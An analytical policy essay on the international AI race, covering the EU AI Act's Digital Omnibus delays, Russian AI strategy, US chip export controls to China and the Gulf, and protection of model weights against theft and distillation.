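The Commission proposed changes to the act in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states gave their final approval in June 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems would have begun.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
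| Commission's power to fine their providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems on their own, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |

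The delay could be permanent for some systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore start selling recruitment software in November 2027 and avoid the duties for as long as it makes no significant changes to the design. A separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities.

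The Omnibus also changed some of the duties. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that AI inside machinery no longer falls directly under the act's high-risk rules. Companies must still help their staff understand AI, but no longer have to ensure that each person reaches a sufficient level. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission had wanted to remove this duty altogether, but the member states and Parliament refused. Firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover gained simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.

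In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She considers the high-risk duties excessive and objects that the Omnibus postponed most of them instead of removing them. However, the delay has a real effect on someone whom a hiring program wrongly rejects in 2027.

### Why Europe delayed

Officially, the delay had two practical reasons, both given in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation. The act relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that tell a company how to meet a general requirement such as "accuracy", and European standards bodies had missed their deadlines. Several member states had also not set up the authorities that were to enforce the rules. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that industry and member states doubted whether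 companies and regulators would be ready.

These delays would probably have led to some postponement even if Europe had no competitors, but they do not explain the whole package. The act already allowed the Commission to write its own specifications if standards came late. In July 2025, when the standards were already known to be late, more than forty heads of European companies asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman refused any pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one. Missing standards are also no reason to lower the maximum fines for mid-sized firms. The wish to make European companies more competitive explains that change better, and the Commission openly described the package as a way to cut their costs.

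American pressure is the third possible reason. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Commission had been discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. Five days after the Commission presented the package, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to looser European digital rules. However, the EU kept the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies and should have been the first to go if American pressure had decided the content.

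The EU relaxed the rules for employers, banks and manufacturers, which mostly use AI rather than build it, and kept the rules for companies that build frontier models. One would expect this from governments worried about the race to spread AI through the economy. Keeping the frontier rules also burdens Europe less than it would the United States, because France's Mistral is the only European developer close to the leaders.

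Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for frontier models by fining providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of certain systems built on general-purpose models and those inside very large online platforms. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the office can inspect companies, demand information and charge up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day an infringement continues. For a company with €100 billion in annual turnover, that is almost €14 million a day.

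### Putin's lesson

The best-known sentence about the AI race comes from an "open lesson" that President Vladimir Putin held for schoolchildren in the Yaroslavl region on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year. According to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), more than a million pupils were expected to watch it online, along with videos about icebreakers, a space launch centre and telemedicine.

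Putin said that whoever came to lead in AI would be "the ruler of the world", as translated in the Associated Press' *Putin* (2017). He then called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly. GantNews reported his promise that if Russia became the leader, it would share its technology with the rest of the world, as it did its nuclear technology. AAP's *Putin* (2017) also reports his prediction that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones lost would have to surrender.

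In context, the talk was closer to a warning about what another country might do than to an announcement that Russia was joining a race to rule the world. Quoted alone, its first sentence sounds like such an announcement. The promise to share is weak evidence of intentions, because Russia was far from leading and gave up nothing by making it. The promise also implied a kind of influence, since Russia's nuclear exports tie customers to Russian fuel and engineers for decades. Three days later Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between states for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.

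### Russia's strategy and its limits

Putin approved a national AI strategy in October 2019, with goals up to 2030. The strategy aimed to make Russia one of the leading countries in AI, and its principles included preventing deliberate harm and reducing the technology's risks. It favoured light regulation. Moscow began a five-year experiment in 2020 that eased data rules for AI developers, and companies signed a voluntary code of ethics in 2021.

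When Putin revised the strategy in February 2024, after two years of full-scale war in Ukraine, the emphasis had moved towards independence from foreign suppliers. He had told a conference the previous November that foreign dominance in AI was unacceptable and that Western models left out Russian culture. The revised strategy set a target of raising the total power of Russia's supercomputers from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least 1 exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 1 exaflop, all the machines running continuously would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a single training run in Biden's order. This comparison is rough, because supercomputers are usually rated on more precise calculations than AI training needs.

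Sanctions are one reason for the modest target. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies banned the export of advanced chips to Russia, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped making chips that Russian companies had designed. Russia's own chip factories are many generations behind. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, leads much of Russian AI development. Its head, German Gref, said in 2023 that graphics processors, the chips used to train large models, were the hardest equipment to replace. At the start of 2025, Putin told the government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI.

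There is little sign that Russia dropped civilian safeguards for fear of falling behind, mainly because it had few. A law of July 2024 made one rule stricter by requiring companies that test new technology under special legal regimes to insure themselves against harming others, including through AI.

The war in Ukraine has had more effect on military AI than any long-term race. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so both have developed software that can finish an attack after the link fails. In the simplest version, a person picks the target and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and choose targets by itself. The claim comes from Russia's enemy and does not include how often the drone picks the right target. Russian officers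 would have reason to accept such a weapon even if the United States and China had no AI programmes.

Russia has also opposed new international limits on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a UN resolution on these weapons, which 166 countries supported. But Russian diplomats had argued for years before the invasion that existing law was sufficient, so neither the war nor the revised strategy created this position.

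The Ukrainians reported finding a small Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made board inside the V2U drone. Sanctions have made it hard for Russia to obtain the thousands of large chips needed to train a frontier model, but a drone needs only one small chip, which is sold for ordinary commercial uses and is much easier to smuggle.

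## Chip exports to China

American companies design most of the best chips for training frontier models, so the US government has some control over how much computing power Chinese companies get. Since 2022 it has both banned and approved chip sales to China, and officials have defended both policies as ways to win the AI race.

Appeals to the AI race can support opposing positions on chip restrictions. On 13 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that any leak of restricted chips "in the AI race gives the Chinese an advantage", according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row escalates*. Four days later a former congressman argued in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that new restrictions could weaken the companies "we need to win the AI race against China".

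### What advanced chips make possible

Training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, would take one chip

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 8,000 years. It would take 30,000 chips a little over three months. The chips also need fast memory and fast links to one another, or they spend much of their time waiting for data. Developers then need more chips to run the finished model, so a company with too few may train a strong model and still be unable to serve millions of users.

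American export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is about 15,800. The table gives the approximate TPP of five Nvidia chips.

| Chip | TPP | May Nvidia sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Not since October 2022 |
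| H800 | 15,800 | Only until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Until April 2025, and again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | With a licence, case by case, since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | No |

Nvidia made the H800 and the H20 for China. The H800 was an H100 with slower links between chips. The H20 has fast memory and runs models well, but training a model on it would take more than six times as long as on an H100.

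### From the first ban to the H200

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the first broad controls on chip exports to China on 7 October 2022 to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". The controls covered chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips, as well as the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia continued selling to China by offering chips with slower links.

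In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed as a criterion for its controls and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area, to stop buyers from combining many small chips. Applications to export to China faced a presumption of denial, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). BIS also began requiring licences for dozens of other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, because Chinese buyers had used middlemen abroad. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains.

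The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule would have let eighteen close allies buy chips freely, capped sales to most other countries, and continued to bar sales to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, saying the rule would burden companies and offend dozens of friendly governments.

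Trump was at first stricter than Biden towards China itself. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, and in July it reversed the decision. According to Alleyne (2025), in *Trump Says the US Will ‘Referee’ Nvidia’s Chip Talks with China*, the government was to take 15 percent of the revenue. That payment is hard to explain as a security measure, because a chip that would help the Chinese army is no less dangerous when the US Treasury gets a share of the price. If the H20 would not help the army, there was little reason to ban it in April.

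On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. The same day, federal prosecutors in Texas announced a case against a network that had smuggled H100 and H200 chips to China. The US attorney there said, "The country that controls these chips will control AI technology." The January 2026 rule implementing Trump's decision required independent testing of the chips in the United States and limited total shipments to China to half of what American customers received.

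Nvidia sold very few H200s to China for months. Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, according to the Arabic technology site Aitnews, which cites Reuters. But Beijing had not given its own approval, and by mid-May Nvidia had not sold any, as Semafor's *Nvidia’s Huang a ‘bargaining chip’ in China* reports. Exports were reportedly still "minimal" in July. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation. If they were all H200s at about $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, roughly a tenth of what Washington had approved.

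On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen two days later, and the legal position did not change. The next day Bessent said that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A week earlier he had said that Trump wanted China to get nothing above an H100, although the administration had been licensing the more capable H200 since January.

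### Sales to the Gulf

Gulf states have the money and electricity for very large data centres, and American officials have long worried that China would benefit from chips sent there. G42, the main AI company in the UAE, agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

During Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. The UAE also promised to align its security rules with American ones and prevent diversion of the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips if they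 met strict security and reporting requirements.

The latest US rule still requires a licence for the UAE but exempts transactions that involve only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The conditions that the US government has described publicly cover who gets the chips and who uses them. They are a form of information security and do not require buyers to check whether the models they train have dangerous abilities.

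### The case for denial

The argument for keeping chips from China has four premises:

1. Computing power largely decides who builds the strongest models.
2. China cannot soon make enough advanced chips itself.
3. American controls keep most of the chips out of Chinese hands.
4. A longer American lead makes the United States safer.

#### Does computing power decide the lead?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supported the first premise in 2024 when he said that his company's problem was chip bans, not money. DeepSeek then reported training its V3 model, the basis for R1, in 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, far fewer chips than American developers were using. This seemed to refute the premise, but the H800s were American chips that were legal to sell to China until October 2023, and a better training method also helps rivals with more chips once they learn it.

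The best Chinese models have stayed six to nine months behind the best American ones, which fits a shortage of chips but does not prove one. The gap is also an unreliable measure of the export controls' effect, because Chinese developers may have used chips that the controls were meant to deny them. After Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models, a White House official accused the company of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and of using others remotely in Thailand (The Straits Times, *Five ways the US and China clash over AI*, 2026). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had used Blackwell chips for their latest models (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). If these claims are true, strong Chinese models are evidence that developers are getting around the controls, not that computing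 power matters little. Developers can also narrow the gap by distillation.

#### How soon can China replace the chips?

Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. But Townhall reports that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in China in the first half of 2025 alone, and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. Shipments can include chips from stock, some with parts that TSMC had made earlier for a front company, and shipment counts don't measure performance. Even so, Kessler's forecast appears to have been a poor guide to how many chips Chinese buyers could get.

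Judging by sales, Chinese chipmakers still seem far behind Nvidia. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese suppliers to sell about $21 billion worth of AI chips in China in 2026, according to Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*. Nvidia forecast total revenue of $130 billion for a single quarter. Nvidia charges high prices, so the gap in computing power is smaller than the gap in revenue, but Chinese companies probably wouldn't risk smuggling if Huawei could meet their needs.

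#### Do the controls work?

Smuggling is the most direct challenge to the third premise. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. In 2026 the Justice Department charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with helping send servers containing Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutions show that some chips got through and that officials are looking for them, but not what proportion of smuggled chips officials catch.

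The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. American authorities began investigating it in 2024. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies breaking the law.

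Chinese companies that can rent computers abroad don't need to smuggle chips. According to Singh, IFP expected remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. For four years the controls applied mainly to moving chips, and lawmakers complained that renting was a loophole.

BIS addressed remote access to US AI chips abroad with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company based in China or another embargoed country. That is the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years on 750 H100s, but a company could use them to repeat DeepSeek V3's run in about five months.

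National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how BIS tried to prevent evasion:

- Linked data centres count together, so a provider cannot stay below the limit by splitting the work between sites.
- Exporters must obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. A refusal to provide enough information is a warning sign they have to resolve.
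- The limit also applies to chips already in place. A data centre serving Chinese companies above it has 90 days to get a licence.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, with an exemption for American companies that report each month.

The rule depends on what a supplier knows, so a customer that hides its owners well may still be able to buy chips. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting model weights.

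#### Does a longer lead make anyone safer?

Amodei wants tighter chip controls partly because a longer lead would give American companies more time to slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (D/e), so a longer lead allows more caution. But a ban can also increase enmity. If controls increased both the lead and enmity by 50%, the leader would be no safer. Stafford and colleagues also warn that a capable enemy just behind may take greater risks than one that has caught up.

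### The case for diffusion

Supporters of selling chips also start from the need to win, but they define winning differently:

1. The prize is a world in which most people build on American technology.
2. Developers who learn to use American chips will go on needing them.
3. Bans make China develop its own chips sooner.
4. The influence gained is worth more than the computing power sold.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this case to Trump himself, arguing that Chinese developers who became used to domestic chips would gain expertise that could one day challenge American leadership. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recalled that Huang and Trump discussed the H200 more than a dozen times before Trump decided, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump*. Lutnick had said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology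 stack".

This argument has some force because programmers write much of the world's AI software for Nvidia's own programming system, and moving it to a Huawei chip takes time. A writer in Townhall, who voted in 1998 for a law that treated American communications satellites as munitions, warns that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. But those manufacturers could build up a supply chain quickly, while China cannot yet replace the most advanced chipmaking machines, which come from one Dutch company, ASML.

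Nvidia once had about 95 percent of China's market for advanced AI chips, according to Aitnews. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of the Chinese AI server market to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). These figures support the third premise less than they first seem to, because much of the recent decline came after Washington had allowed sales again. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and held back the H200, and in May 2026 its customs officers began stopping a gaming chip that AI developers had been buying. Trump said that China had chosen not to approve the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips.

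China had been subsidising its chip industry since at least 2014, long before the American controls, which probably made that effort more urgent. Kyle Chan, the Brookings specialist, told The Korea Times that China had made real progress on its own supply chain since the controls surprised Beijing in 2022. Renewed sales would not necessarily make Chinese companies dependent again. Because Washington banned the H20 and then allowed it within three months, Chinese officials would have good reason not to rely on American suppliers, however attractive their chips.

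The fourth premise is hardest to defend for the H200. One approved customer with its full quota of 75,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in about 39 days. That quota is also a hundred times what a foreign data centre may now provide to a Chinese company without a licence. Selling older chips for everyday use is a smaller risk. The argument is also stronger in countries other than China, where a data centre full of American chips may keep Huawei out. However, Kessler expected Huawei to sell most or all of its 2025 output in China, which would leave few or no chips for the Gulf that year.

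### Who prevailed

Commercial interests won several important disputes over sales to China in 2025. Nvidia got the H20 ban reversed, and then won permission to sell the H200. Eastland reports in *US Congress Moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia also led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips before companies could ship them to China.

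Huang pressed Trump to allow sales of Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell line, but the administration sided with security officials and refused. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick had all advised against the sales, so Lutnick did not always side with Nvidia.

US departments openly disagreed over Megaspeed. Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted for months to blacklist the company, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026)). Business Today cites a New York Times report that Nvidia had intervened to stop a Commerce investigation. A person familiar with the BIS inquiry denied this to the Associated Press.

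Concern about trade with China may have mattered as much as Nvidia's profits. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* reports that people who knew of the discussions told Axios that Lutnick feared a listing would worsen trade tensions. The Commerce Department denied a reported confrontation between Lutnick and Bessent. But before it listed Megaspeed, the department had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025 and had held off listing DeepSeek and the Chinese memory maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A government that put the AI race first would not usually spare a rival's companies to protect a trade truce.

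On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence considered Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, a Chinese asset. China called the spying claims groundless. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In the meantime BIS issued its rule on remote access, stating that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Officials had long known about Megaspeed and remote access, so embarrassment over the scandal explains the rule's timing better than any new assessment of China's progress.

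Congress may restrict chip exports further. By 4 December House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the defence bill, which still had to pass. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to trace where exported chips go. The American chip industry's trade association calls the required security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

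At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said that the best chips should go to American companies. Senator Jim Banks, who had sponsored the Gain AI Act, reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it. Huang replied that he did not know the details of the bill.

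## Protecting AI models from theft

The race models predict that a government that wants to stay ahead in AI has a strong reason to keep its developers' AI models from rivals. Yet *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, judged that AI projects "fall far short of state-proof security". In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of an industry task force on the problem said that model weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' laptops.

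The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because national security specialists told RAND (2024), an American research organisation, that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. RAND also counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral.

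### What a thief can take

Of the things a thief could steal, the weights come closest to the complete model. According to estimates RAND collected, training GPT-4 cost about $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, so the owner loses its lead in that model on the day of the theft. The thief still needs chips, but a shortage of them only limits how many people can use the model, and an intelligence agency may need it for only a few.

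*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the theft of model weights could erase "potentially years" of advantage. That seems too high for the United States and China, because the best American models are only about six to nine months ahead of China's. Its point about misuse is stronger, since a thief could remove the safeguards, as users of open-weight models already can, and pass the model on to others.

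Training methods can also be stolen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a stolen method gives the thief no working model but can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The method is of little use to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a rival six months behind in methods would need about 1.7 times as much computing power to match the leader.

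Methods are also harder to guard than weights, because a method may fit into a few sentences while the weights take up a terabyte or more. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that someone could give away the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a conversation at a party.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which requires no break-in and leaves the original weights where they are.

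### RAND's five levels

RAND published its standard for protecting weights in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, armed break-ins and attacks on outdated software. They defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
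|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
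| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Strong protection in one place does not make up for weak protection elsewhere, because a thief who finds a forgotten second copy of the weights does not need to break the encryption on the first.

The limit on outgoing data, which begins at level 4, relies on the weights being large. If hardware let only 100 kilobytes leave the room each second, enough for roughly 17,000 English words, an intruder who controlled every computer inside would still need almost four months to send out one terabyte. A service with millions of customers would need a higher limit, which would shorten the theft. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work and whether a company could operate under them.

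They agreed on levels 1 and 2, and disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### How far the developers have got

Some developers commit to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to RAND's security level 3, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Others have made no public commitment on security. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had added protection against criminal groups and most other thieves, but did not claim to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended level 4 for a future model that could fully automate AI research.

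Outsiders have to take these statements largely on trust. RAND said that its levels were not a compliance regime, so a company could not be certified as meeting them. Level 3 does call for an elite outside team to attack the company's systems with inside knowledge of their design, but the company can keep the results private, and has a fair reason to, since publishing its weaknesses would help thieves.

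In 2024 RAND wrote that level 5 was "currently not possible". Two later studies reach more optimistic conclusions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes level 5 data centers for running trained models and argues that engineers could build them now with proven technology. Users would have to accept fixed software, few connections and little physical access, so RAND recommends these data centers for national security, emergency response and trials.

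Protecting a laboratory that is still developing its models is harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the industry task force, plans for an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its design keeps the weights in enclaves cut off from the internet, each inside a single building. Staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. The draft acknowledges that this might rule out training one model at several sites at once.

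The task force hopes to give laboratories the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It wants a laboratory to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. That is as long as the lower estimates of the American lead, but development could continue during the switch. Some of the work has to start years earlier because chipmakers take years to add new security features, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for some of their protection. Private companies may also be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, so the leading laboratories evidently take the problem seriously.

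### When a delay pays

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its foreign rival. Hardening its systems would take two months, during which its models would not improve, and would reduce the chance of theft from p to 10 percent. A theft would erase the whole lead.

If the developer carries on, it can expect to keep 6 × (1 − p) months of its lead. If it stops to harden, it can expect to keep 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 months. The two are equal when p is 40 percent, so the delay pays if the chance of theft without it is higher than that. With a lead of L months, a delay of d months and a remaining chance of theft q, the delay pays when

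(L − d)(1 − q) > L(1 − p).

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In each row below, q is still 10 percent.

| Situation | Delay pays if the chance of theft is above |
|---|---|
| Six-month lead, two months' delay | 40% |
| Twelve-month lead, two months' delay | 25% |
| Three-month lead, two months' delay | 70% |
| Six-month lead, hardening alongside other work costs half a month | 18% |
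| Six-month lead, two months' delay, theft removes only half the lead | 73% |

The prediction that a race strengthens protection against theft holds for easy measures, such as taking model weights off laptops. Other measures delay development, as safety tests do, so developers must trade them off against speed. A developer just ahead of its rival has the least reason to accept such a delay, although it may feel the most threatened.

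The last row could apply if the thief gets the weights but not the methods, and the owner soon replaces the stolen model with a better one. Other considerations favour hardening. One round may protect several later models, and the developer can use the two months to test the model it already has. The calculation also leaves out what criminals or a hostile army might do with a stolen model.

Nobody knows the probability that a model will be stolen, and a company that has never detected a foreign intelligence service in its network cannot conclude that none was there. Two sensible managers could therefore reach opposite decisions about security at the same laboratory.

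### Why a company may put it off

A theft can also harm the country more than the company. The company keeps its own copy of the model and can go on selling access to it. A foreign army or intelligence agency would have good reason to use the stolen copy quietly, and if it did, few customers would leave. Much of the loss would then fall on the government, which would face a better-equipped rival, and on the victims of any attacks. The company, however, bears most of the burden of the delay that security measures cause.

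The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* gives a rough idea of that cost. It estimates that a 100-megawatt American data centre that opens a year late loses more than $500 million over its lifetime. The estimate covers delays from any cause, such as waiting for a grid connection. If losses scale with the size of the site and the length of the delay, a two-month delay to a site ten times as large would cost about $830 million.

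Suppose that hardening causes this delay and reduces the chance of theft by 30 percentage points, and that a theft would cost the company $2 billion and the rest of the country $4 billion. (Both losses are invented for the example.) Hardening would save the company 0.3 × $2 billion = $600 million on average, which is less than it costs, so the company would not do it. The country as a whole, including the company, would save $1.8 billion on average, more than twice the cost of hardening. The company would choose to harden only if a theft would cost it more than about $2.8 billion.

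Competition among American developers widens the gap between what a company loses by pausing and what the country loses. If the second-best American developer is one month behind the best, a two-month pause by the leader would drop it to second place but shorten the country's lead over China by only one month. A rule that applied to all American developers would remove this disadvantage, and a subsidy could cover part of the expense.

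Companies have strong reasons of their own to protect their models. The model is usually an AI developer's most valuable property, and if a theft became public, it could frighten investors and customers. These reasons are probably enough for the first three security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can reach those levels of protection for their methods within recognisable corporate structures. The higher levels add measures such as shielded buildings and limits on researchers' travel, which cost much more and mainly protect against foreign states.

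### The distillation charges

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that outsiders had used their models for unauthorised distillation. Anthropic reported that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries, according to the national security site Lawfare. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among the companies that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed. Anthropic later said it had disrupted further attacks from seven laboratories in China (Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*).

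The US government has made the same accusation. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a more detailed joint advisory. It names six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai, and the American models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

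The agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports their claim that the companies sent requests by several routes to get around access restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. Using many accounts defeats one of the safeguards in RAND's level 3, a limit on how many questions each account may ask. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could have passed as busy customers.

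Developers can also obtain a model's answers without querying it themselves. Some foreign buyers have bought records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Tighter checks on new accounts would not stop this trade.

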